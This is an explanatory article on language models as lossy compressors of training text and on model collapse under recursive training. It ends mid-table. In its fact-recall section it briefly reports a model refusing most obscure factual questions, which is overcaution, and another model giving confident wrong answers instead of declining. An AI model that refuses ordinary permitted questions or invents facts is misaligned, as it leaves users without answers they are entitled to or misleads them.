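# Language models as lossy compressors of human knowledge, and the risks of training them on their own output

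## What do compression and recursive training mean?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one by running an enormous body of mostly human writing through a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units, and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions fit the writing. The finished network is much smaller than that writing, and nobody can recover all of the writing from it. Some researchers therefore describe training as lossy compression, which means storing data in less space by discarding part of it. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), for instance, treats most of a model's early training as a slow compression of its data. Language models also write, and some of their writing becomes training data for later models. This can cause damage called model collapse if each model loses some information and the next can learn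 only from what remains.

### How a language model learns to predict

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Chatbots answer questions the same way, because text that opens with a question usually continues with an answer.

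The numbers inside the network are its parameters. They hold whatever it learned from its training text, because the text is no longer there when the model runs. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program hides the next token of a passage, has the network predict it, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is already in the passage. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to study English. One player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter, and the other corrects each wrong guess. In Shannon's example,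 the guesser needed help with the first three letters of "room" but guessed the M correctly. Most of the corrections fell near the beginnings of words.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model, usually on much less text and on text of a chosen kind. In instruction tuning, a common form, the text consists of tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models compress text. They studied mainly pretrained models because, they note, fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text, only responses to queries.

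### Why prediction is compression

Shannon's game can be used to compress text. Suppose two people always make the same guess about the next letter, and one of them has a passage that the other wants. The first person can send just a list of corrections to the wrong guesses, because the second will guess every other letter correctly. The list gets shorter as the pair get better at guessing.

Information theory makes this exact. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and the best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol with probability p. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4, and one more for each further halving. In the textbook's example, "all" takes about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6.

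If a source produces only four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 fit these probabilities perfectly, and a reader can always tell where each code word ends. Suppose two people have the probabilities wrong. One assumes all four symbols are equally common. The other reverses the list, giving A 1/8 and D 1/2. Each designs the best code for the probabilities they assume.

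| Symbol | True probability | Bits, true probabilities | Bits, all equal | Bits, list backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average per symbol | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |

The averages weight each symbol's code length by how often the symbol actually occurs. With the right probabilities, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the source, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, and Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol on average.

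The other two averages are cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per symbol when symbols arrive with the true probabilities p but the code is based on other probabilities q, so H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q. It never falls below the entropy. Using the wrong probabilities adds 0.25 bits per symbol for the person who thinks every symbol is equally common, and 0.875 for the person who has the list backwards.

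Nobody can compute the entropy of English this way, because its true probabilities are unknown. But a model's cross-entropy is easy to estimate by averaging −log₂ q over the tokens of a long text that the model did not train on. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In the four-symbol example, perplexity is about 3.4 for someone with the right probabilities, exactly 4 for the person who treats the symbols as equally common, and about 6.2 for the person with the list backwards.

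Real text gives larger numbers. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, reports on three very simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The perplexity was 962 for a model that used only the overall frequency of each word, 170 for one that took the preceding word into account, and 109 for one that took the preceding two words into account.

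Cross-entropy is also the quantity that pretraining reduces. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard way of training a language model therefore also trains a compressor. To turn a model's predictions into a compressed file, Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each token in the text, it narrows the interval to a sub-interval whose share of the previous one equals the probability the model gave that token. It then stores the shortest binary number inside the final interval, and anyone with the same model can retrace the steps from that number and recover the text exactly.

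Delétang and colleagues tested the method on a gigabyte of Wikipedia, which the ordinary compression program gzip reduces to 32.3% of its original size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 reduced it to 8.9%, even though it received the text in separate chunks of only 2,048 bytes. But decompressing the file also requires the model, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the model counts as part of the compressed file, the total is about fourteen times the size of the original.

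### Lossless and lossy compression

Arithmetic coding is lossless, meaning that the decompressed data is identical to the original. ZIP compression is also lossless, and has to be, because a spreadsheet with a few digits changed would be misleading. Lossy compression gives up exactness to make a file smaller. Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail that the eye would hardly notice, and no program can restore that detail afterwards.

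A language model can be used for either lossless or lossy compression. With the model and the arithmetic code for a text, one can reconstruct the text exactly. But developers normally keep only the model, without such a code for their training data. The model alone produces text that resembles the training data but only occasionally matches it word for word. This is the idea behind the popular comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web.

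### Distributions and their tails

A distribution is a set of possible outcomes and the probability of each. The four-symbol source has a distribution, and a language model outputs a new one at every step. Human writing as a whole also has one, though nobody could write it down. The tail of a distribution contains the rare cases, which in human writing are uncommon words, obscure facts, unusual phrasings and views that few people hold.

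Language has a long tail of rare words. In the text of Jurafsky and Martin's book, according to *N-gram Language Models*, "the" accounts for about 6% of the words, while "polyphonic" accounts for fewer than two in a million. A code built on these frequencies uses about 4 bits for "the" and about 19 for "polyphonic". If a model wrongly halved the probability of "polyphonic", it would need one extra bit each time the word came up, about once in 550,000 words, so its cross-entropy would hardly change. The tail as a whole affects the average more than any single word in it, but a good cross-entropy score is still weak evidence that a model has retained any particular rare item.

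### How model text becomes training data

Recursive training starts with a model trained on text that people wrote. Some of that model's output then goes into the training data for the next model, and the cycle repeats. Each round is called a generation. Training data that a model wrote or rewrote is called synthetic data, and it enters the cycle in several ways.

Some machine-written text enters training data unintentionally. Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages, and a web page seldom states whether a person or a machine wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin name Common Crawl as the main source for open language models. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that takes a snapshot of the publicly accessible web roughly once a month, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and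 colleagues (2026) ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Companies that run their own crawlers draw on the same web. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports in its training summary for Claude Opus 5 that it collected crawled data from March 2024 to July 2026, a period that began more than a year after ChatGPT's public release.

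Developers also add model-written text to training data on purpose. They may use a model to write more worked mathematics than people have published, or to produce a cleaner version of a messy web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* includes synthetic data among the more than 10 trillion text tokens on which the company trained that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, a technical document released with the model, lists synthetic data from other models alongside material from the internet. Developers know where the text they commission came from and can check it before they use it, but they often have to guess the origin of text on crawled pages.

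A developer may also want a new model to behave like an existing one, perhaps because the new one is smaller and cheaper to run. The existing model, called the teacher, answers a large number of prompts, and the developer trains the new model, the student, to reproduce the answers. These answers are synthetic data too, but their purpose is to make the student resemble the teacher, so the student can easily take on the teacher's gaps and habits as well. A teacher can also judge responses. In the stage of training that Jurafsky and Martin call preference alignment, the model learns to favor the better of two candidate responses, and either a person or another language model decides which is better.

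Whether recursive training is cause for concern depends first on what a model loses when it compresses human writing, because a model that lost nothing of value would pass on only good copies. It also depends on whether the loss grows with each generation or levels off, and on what developers could do to stop it growing. Successive models could write duller prose and recall fewer obscure facts without becoming more dangerous, so anyone who thinks recursive training makes AI systems unsafe has to explain how these losses lead to danger.

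## In what sense is a language model a lossy compressor of human knowledge?

A language model compresses text without loss when paired with a code, but its parameters alone hold only an incomplete record of its training text. Only this incomplete record matters for recursive training, because the next model is trained on the output without any code for recovering the original text.

### Exact compression with a model and a code

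Delétang and colleagues ran their arithmetic coding experiments on photographs and speech as well as Wikipedia text. The models they used are now old, and the largest was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. The researchers cut the photographs into grayscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels, wrote each pixel as one byte, and gave the model one patch at a time. They cut audiobook recordings into pieces of the same length, 2,048 bytes.

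The paper's abstract says that Chinchilla compressed the pictures to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, but the paper's table of results gives 48.0% and 21.0%. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed the pictures more than PNG, a standard image format (58.5%), and the speech more than FLAC, a standard audio format (30.3%).

Chinchilla was almost certainly not trained on these pictures or recordings, since its training data consisted of web text, code and books. It found regularities in the first bytes of each piece and used them to predict the rest. A small compressed file therefore does not prove that the model has stored the content.

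As with Llama 2, the result changes once the model counts as part of the compressed file. Each test collection was one gigabyte, and with Chinchilla included the total is about 140 times that size. A much smaller model, with 3.2 million parameters and trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia sample, reduced the whole gigabyte to 17.7% of its original size with the model included, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary compression program LZMA2. But it more than doubled the size of the pictures and the speech. For any given amount of data, the total starts to grow again once the model passes a certain size.

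Instead of sending the parameters, the sender can transmit the program that trains the model, and the receiver can train an identical copy as the text arrives. The parameters then add nothing to the file, but both sides have to run the training, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

### What a lossy compressor keeps

Information theory describes lossy compression by its rate, the number of bits kept about the original, and its distortion, the error in what can be recovered from those bits. A lower rate usually means more distortion, and a JPEG's quality setting controls this trade-off. Measuring distortion requires first deciding what counts as an error. For a JPEG it is a visible flaw, and in pretraining it is a poor prediction of the text that follows.

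The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, applies this idea to prediction. Let X be the text so far and Y the text that comes next. Let Z be the representation of X inside the network, meaning the list of numbers that the network computes from it. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and I(Y;Z) is the number that it reveals about Y. The best representation is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

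I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

Each bit kept about the input adds to the total, and each bit that helps with prediction subtracts β, the weight given to prediction.

Suppose a sentence begins with one of eight equally likely subjects, four singular and four plural, and the next word is always "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Identifying the subject takes 3 bits, but predicting the next word takes only 1.

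| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact subject | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only singular or plural | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the best representation keeps whether the subject is singular and discards which subject it was. At β = ½, prediction has so little weight that the best choice is to keep nothing. In real text, discarding the subject would harm prediction more, because its identity affects many later words. But even there, a detail that rarely helps to predict anything is a good candidate for removal, however much a reader might care about it.

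In *Learning is Forgetting*, published in April 2026, Conklin and colleagues estimated both kinds of mutual information for OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in training. Early on, I(Y;Z) rose as the model's predictions improved. Once that improvement began to level off, I(X;Z) fell, so the representations held less information about the input but remained about as useful for prediction. A 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. A 1-billion-parameter version completed the early phase but then slowly moved away from efficient compression.

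The researchers also compared 47 open models from six families. They divided I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z) to get the share of retained information that was useful for prediction. This ratio correlated with average scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), but I(Y;Z) alone did not (r = 0.08). The better models carried less irrelevant information about the input. But the ratio did not predict how well a model followed precise instructions. The amount of information a model carried about which of two responses people prefer correlated more strongly with the average scores (r = 0.76).

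These estimates are rough. The method compares the direction of each representation with 100 random reference directions and ignores its length. Such methods tend to underestimate entropy, so Conklin and colleagues use the numbers only to compare models on the same text. Their most reliable estimates cover no more than three tokens at a time, although the models process passages of up to 512 tokens. They could not calculate the true limit of compression for large vocabularies, so they measured distance from a simpler, generally looser limit. Earlier researchers found that in some small networks the compression phase depends on which mathematical function the units use, and that networks can generalize without that phase.

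There is a larger gap between this experiment and the claim about weights. Z is what the network computes while it reads a passage, so the experiment measures how much of the current input the network retains. A network could discard most of each passage as it reads and still have memorized other passages during training, so finding out how much training text the weights hold requires a separate measurement.

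### How much the weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a model that gives a correct answer may have either stored it or worked it out. In its example, a training text states the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model that can multiply could produce without having stored it.

To rule this out, they trained small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and every string 704. Because no rule predicts a random token, a model can need fewer than 11 bits per token only for strings it has stored. The total number of bits saved across all the strings therefore measures how much the model has stored. The researchers gave each model larger and larger collections until that total stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters,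 the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings.

Measured storage capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

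Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter. They used artificial facts, each with an entity, an attribute and a value, according to Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Morris and colleagues add that the estimate relied on quantization, the storing of each parameter with fewer bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-data method to two-layer models that had to learn an arbitrary answer to each short arithmetic question. They got only 0.785 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the model and the task, but all three estimates are far below the 16 bits that a parameter commonly takes up on disk.

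At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 trillion characters at four characters per token.

How much space that text needs depends on how far English can be compressed. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) combined an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model with arithmetic coding and compressed Wikipedia text to 0.71 bits per character. That figure is probably too low for text in general, because the model's training data seems to have included Wikipedia. A newly released book took 0.84 bits per character. At 0.7 bits per character, 60 trillion characters need 42 trillion bits, or a little over 5 terabytes, which is about 1,460 times what the 8-billion-parameter model can hold. With the same capacity per parameter, the much larger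 Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 182 gigabytes, so a text collection of that size would still be about 29 times its capacity.

The calculation leaves out several things. The web contains many copies of the same text, and a second copy adds almost no information. But the coder predicts each token from a limited window of preceding text, so it uses nearly as many bits for the second copy as for the first. The information content is therefore below 5 terabytes, although more than 99.9% of the text would have to be redundant in this way for the rest to fit in the smaller model. The 0.7 figure comes from lowercase English without punctuation, while the training data included computer code and other languages. The 3.6 figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters.

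More importantly, the calculation counts bits of text, which are not units of knowledge. Many of the bits in an article record choices such as whether to write "large" or "big" and which of two facts to put first. A rule can also replace any number of its instances, so someone who knows how to multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having memorized it. The calculation therefore proves that the weights cannot contain the whole training text word for word, but not that they have lost 99.9% of what people know.

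When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates, the models at first memorized passages. Once the collection exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to rely on patterns that many passages shared. With a large enough collection, it reproduced passages from its training text no more often than passages that were not in that text. A model probably does not store the exact wording of a typical page that appears only once in a huge collection.

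### Which facts survive

Some facts, such as the year a university was founded, do not follow from any pattern. Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and no general understanding of universities can supply them.

Li built a test of 1,400 questions about such facts, split evenly into seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a museum, bridge or sports club was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their research area and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size. A question went into a tier if that tier's reference model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or other errors, Li scored 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

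Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation between models. The gains depended on how obscure the facts were. A tenfold increase added 7 points on the easiest tier, where even small models did well, 30 on the fourth tier, and only 2 on the hardest. The best commercial models answered 22% to 28% of the hardest questions correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

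Newer models were no better at factual recall than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and, after adjusting for size, found an improvement of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had followed a trend that other researchers reported for general capability, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that requires much more reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have found ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters, but apparently no comparable way to store more isolated facts.

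Reasoning before answering helped little. Li tested 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, which raised scores by 2.3 points on average and not at all on the hardest tier.

Part of the relationship with size is built into the test, because Li chose questions that larger reference models answered and smaller ones did not. Five of the reference models are among the 93. The other 88 did not have to follow the same line, though, and leaving out each model in turn barely changed the fit. Larger models also tend to train on more text, so parameter count may not explain the whole relationship. The test counts a refusal as ignorance, which affects cautious commercial models most. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions on the fifth tier, where the earlier model refused 15%.

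The results also indicate that models keep more facts about popular subjects. For 78 places and institutions with English Wikipedia pages, page views correlated strongly with the share of models that answered correctly (r = 0.77). But models can still miss details about famous subjects, which people often mention without saying, for example, when they opened. Among the most prominent places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47%.

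The pattern was similar for computer scientists. On average, models recognized 44% of researchers in programming languages and 18% of those in computer architecture, although the architecture researchers had more citations. Li suggests that models may learn less from research papers than from the tutorials, blog posts and course pages that discuss them, but did not measure how much of that material exists. If this is right, a model is more likely to lose a valuable source that few people discuss than a mediocre one that many people repeat.

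### Books stored nearly word for word

Some texts survive compression almost intact. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times as extensively as the researchers' worst-case estimates. The heavily memorized books included works by Lewis Carroll, F. Scott Fitzgerald and James Joyce, along with books still in copyright by J. K. Rowling, J. R. R. Tolkien and others. The researchers reconstructed one highly memorized book, but they caution that a high memorization measurement does not guarantee that a book can be reconstructed. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites later work on near-verbatim copying and on models that companies sell access to.

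This is compatible with the limits on storage. At 0.84 bits per character, a novel of 600,000 characters needs about 63 kilobytes, so 3.6 gigabytes could in principle hold about 57,000 such novels and nothing else. A model probably keeps certain books because their text is repeated in the training data. Copies, excerpts and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, and training on each one can make the same words more probable. A model can therefore contain long stretches of a best-selling novel and nothing from a local history that has only one copy online.

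### Blurry JPEG, frozen concentrate or simulator

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) made the comparison between language models and lossy compression famous in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The essay opens in 2013 at a German construction company, where workers photocopied the floor plan of a house. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The photocopier used lossy compression, and its mistakes were hard to spot because the wrong numbers were legible.

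In the essay's central passage, which the blog post *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* reproduces, Chiang writes that ChatGPT likewise retains much of the web's information but only approximates its wording. Its output does not look blurred because the sentences are fluent. Chiang uses this comparison to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

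The comparison to a JPEG works well for ordinary web pages, whose exact words the weights mostly cannot hold, but less well for famous books. A JPEG applies the same quality setting to a whole picture, while a language model may keep one text almost perfectly and lose another entirely.

The comparison to lossy compression also fits some of the facts that models invent. In Li's test, models gave the wrong year in 37% to 47% of answers about founding dates, but the wrong capital city less than 1% of the time. When the year is missing from the weights, any plausible four-digit number can take its place, much as 14.13 replaced the other room sizes.

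A JPEG viewer must put some color in every pixel, but a language model that lacks a fact can say that it does not know. On the three hardest tiers, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98% of the time. In the same situation, the smaller versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 3% to 4% of the time. Lossy storage explains why the fact is missing, but training after pretraining strongly affects whether the model makes one up.

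Invented facts may also pass from one model to another. Li counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. For models from different companies, the typical rate was zero. But the rate was between 36% and 50% when Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was compared with each of several other companies' models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Training on those models' output could explain this. The evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because many of these comparisons rest on a few dozen questions or fewer and nobody outside Baidu can check how it trained the model.

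The JPEG comparison is weakest when language models generalize beyond their training text. A language model can add two numbers that never appeared together in that text, whereas blurring a photograph of one house does not produce an accurate picture of another. The language model Chinchilla compressed photographs after learning mostly from text, and AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had written down.

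In *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow instead compares a language model to frozen orange juice concentrate. He points out that a Wikipedia article is only one of many equally good articles that people could have written on its subject, so a language model does not need to recover the actual article. It can discard whatever distinguishes that article from the other good ones, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and add fresh randomness when someone asks for text.

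Fortnow states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program p describes a set of m acceptable articles, and x is a typical member of that set. Then:

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

The length of p, written |p|, is the number of bits needed to describe what all the acceptable articles have in common. The remaining log₂ m bits pick out the one that somebody wrote. An ideal model would keep p and discard the rest.

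This explains paraphrase better than the JPEG analogy does, because a good paraphrase is not a damaged copy. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a compressed image departs from a definite original, while a question to a chatbot usually has many acceptable answers. When they asked a model to restate its answer briefly before they compressed it, the compressed version was about half the size.

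The orange juice comparison is weak because the discarded bits, unlike water, can include details the reader needs. Which differences between texts count as random therefore depends on what the reader needs from them. Suppose a university opened in 1887, and the set of plausible articles about it includes some that say 1887 and some that say 1891. Drawing one at random gives a fluent article that may be false. Similarly, a witness's account of an accident is valuable for the details that distinguish it from other plausible accounts. Fortnow accepts that real models will make mistakes, and attributes them to the difficulty of finding an ideal p. But even a perfect search would lose the founding year if the chosen set included articles with different years.

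A reader's comment below Fortnow's post defends the comparison between ChatGPT and a JPEG. The commenter argues that ChatGPT does try to recreate the original, if the original is the knowledge in the text and not its exact words. The comparison then holds, but we can no longer check the copy as simply as we can check a JPEG, by putting it beside the original and looking for differences.

Other critics of Chiang prefer to call a language model a simulator. On this view, the model continues whatever situation the prompt sets up, and the chatbot that people talk to is one character it can play. The same model may fail a problem as a general assistant and solve it when the prompt describes an algebra teacher. Unlike the JPEG and juice comparisons, this one accounts for how heavily the output depends on the prompt. Because of that dependence, a wrong answer does not prove that the information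 is absent from the weights. The simulator comparison also leaves room for continuations that resemble nothing in the training text. But if the weights do not contain the date of an obscure treaty, having the model play a historian will not supply it, and the comparison offers no way to predict which dates are missing.

### Looking sources up

Many chatbots can now search the web or a collection of documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval. The program adds the text it finds to the prompt, so the model can read and quote it. Reviewing earlier research, Li notes that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts where a model's own memory fails. Li's test therefore measures what the weights hold, and a model with a good search tool could score far higher without storing more.

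Retrieval weakens one of Chiang's complaints. His essay's subtitle contrasts ChatGPT, which offers paraphrases, with Google, which offers quotes. A chatbot with a search tool can provide both, along with a link that lets the reader check the wording.

The weights still affect the answer, because the model has to detect when a search is needed, choose suitable search terms and select which results to rely on. A model that has retained nothing about a minority interpretation of an event may never search for that interpretation. It may also drop details when it summarizes what it finds. And some of what people have written is not available to the search tool.

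Retrieval also does not change a model's weights. If a developer uses the model to write training data with no sources in the prompt, the next model receives only what those weights can reproduce.

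## Why would repeated training on model output lose information?

The simplest form of recursive training is a pure loop, in which the first model learns from human writing and each later model learns only from the previous one's output. In practice, developers mix human and machine text, but the pure loop is the easiest case to analyze, and most theories of model collapse begin with it.

The best-known theory comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early model collapse, a model starts to lose the tail of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

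### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three errors that accumulate over generations. The most important comes from finite sampling. A training set is a limited sample of what the previous model could have written, so by chance it leaves out some rare items and contains too many copies of others. A larger sample reduces this error, and an infinite one would remove it.

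Limited expressiveness is the error a model makes because it cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. Suppose measurements fall into two tight clusters, one around −10 and one around 10, and someone fits a single bell curve to them. The curve peaks at 0, where there are no measurements. If there are no other errors, this damage happens only in the first generation, because a second bell curve can match the first exactly. A language model too small to store every founding year in its training text makes the same kind of error, and a successor of the same size could in principle copy its guesses without losing more information.

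Imperfect learning occurs when training fails to find the best model that the network could represent. The training algorithm and the choice of what to optimize both favor some solutions over others, so this error would remain even with unlimited data.

The errors also affect each other. A more flexible network can follow the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit chance features of its training sample. The next generation then learns those features as if they were part of the original distribution.

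### How rare items disappear

Finite sampling alone can cause information loss. Suppose each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training data, and each training set consists of M items, such as words, facts or phrasings, drawn independently from the previous model. An item with probability q is missing from all M draws with probability (1 − q)^M. If q is 0.001 and M is 1,000, the training set contains one copy on average, but 37% of the time it contains none. The next model then never produces the item, so no later model can learn it.

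Items that survive also change in frequency. If the item happens to turn up three times, the next model treats it as three times as common as before. An item's frequency keeps changing until it reaches 0, when the item has vanished, or 1, when nothing else is left. Both values are permanent, and there is always some chance of reaching one of them, so after enough generations a single item remains. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this outcome total collapse.

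Any item in the original data can be the one that survives. Sampling does not change an item's expected frequency, so an item that starts at frequency q still has an expected frequency of q after any number of generations. Its actual frequency must eventually reach 0 or 1, so it reaches 1 with probability q. Even an item that makes up 60% of the original data has a 40% chance of eventually vanishing.

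How long this takes depends on how common the item was. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyzed an item that occurs λ times in the original data. When the training sets are large, it survives k generations with a probability of about

1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

The value of gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k, so the time to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to the number of original copies. The formula gives these chances of survival:

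| Copies in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Total collapse is much slower than early collapse. It takes on the order of M generations, where M is the number of tokens in each training set. With a million tokens, that would be about a million generations, so early collapse is the more realistic concern.

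Real language models do not meet all the conditions of this analysis. A neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can reappear. A lost fact is harder to recover. For example, a model that has lost a founding year would produce the correct one only as one of many plausible guesses.

### Why variety shrinks

Similar losses occur with quantities that vary continuously, such as height. Suppose each generation draws M values from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and uses their mean and variance to define the curve for the next generation. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if M stays fixed, the variance tends to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This holds even if the original data are not Gaussian, as long as they vary.

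The shrinking variance is surprising because each estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the variance of the curve that produced the sample. But the errors multiply. As Suresh and colleagues show, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor

χ²/(M − 1),

where χ² is the sum of M − 1 squared draws from a standard Gaussian. This factor averages exactly 1.

As a simpler example, suppose the variance rises or falls by 50% in each generation, with equal probability. After one rise and one fall, in either order, it is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times its original value. The four equally likely results after two generations are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 times the original variance. They still average 1, but three of the four are below 1. After many generations, almost every run has a tiny variance, and a few extremely rare runs with an enormous variance keep the average at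 1.

With the real factor, the variance typically shrinks by a factor of about exp(−1/(M − 1)) per generation. It halves in roughly 69 generations when M is 100 and in roughly 6 when M is 10. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns against relying on averages for this reason. An average is taken over infinitely many hypothetical runs, but developers may train only a few generations of language models.

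The same warning applies to the growing distance from the original distribution. The mean takes a random step in each generation, which adds 1/M of the original variance to its expected squared distance from its starting point. But the steps shrink along with the variance, and Ott (2025) proved in *Context Collapse* that in almost every run the mean settles at a finite value. The usual result is therefore a narrow spike away from the original mean. The expected squared distance grows without limit only because the mean ends up extremely far away in rare runs.

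Ott also found that if generation i uses Mᵢ draws, the variance tends to zero with probability 1 if and only if the sum 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + … is infinite. The sum is infinite if the training set stays the same size or grows by a fixed amount each generation, but finite if it grows with the square of the generation number. Even when the variance is certain to vanish, it can shrink very slowly. If generation i uses 100 × i draws, the variance would typically take about 10³⁰ generations to halve.

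Language models train on trillions of tokens. Suresh and colleagues conclude that if models make nearly the best possible estimates, they may take a very large number of generations to forget relatively common words and phrases. Finite sampling alone therefore mainly threatens the rarest items. If common material disappears within a few generations, something else must be responsible.

### How decoding cuts the tail faster

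One possible cause is decoding, the way a program chooses tokens from a model's probabilities. Programs often favor likely tokens because unlikely ones are more often mistakes.

A common method is to lower the temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one makes likely tokens even more likely. Another method, top-p sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest.

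Take the textbook's four continuations of "So long and thanks for", and suppose that every model learns perfectly from unlimited data:

| Method and generation | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.5, generation 1 | 58% | 33% | 7% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5, generation 2 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 0.5, generation 3 | 91% | 9% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
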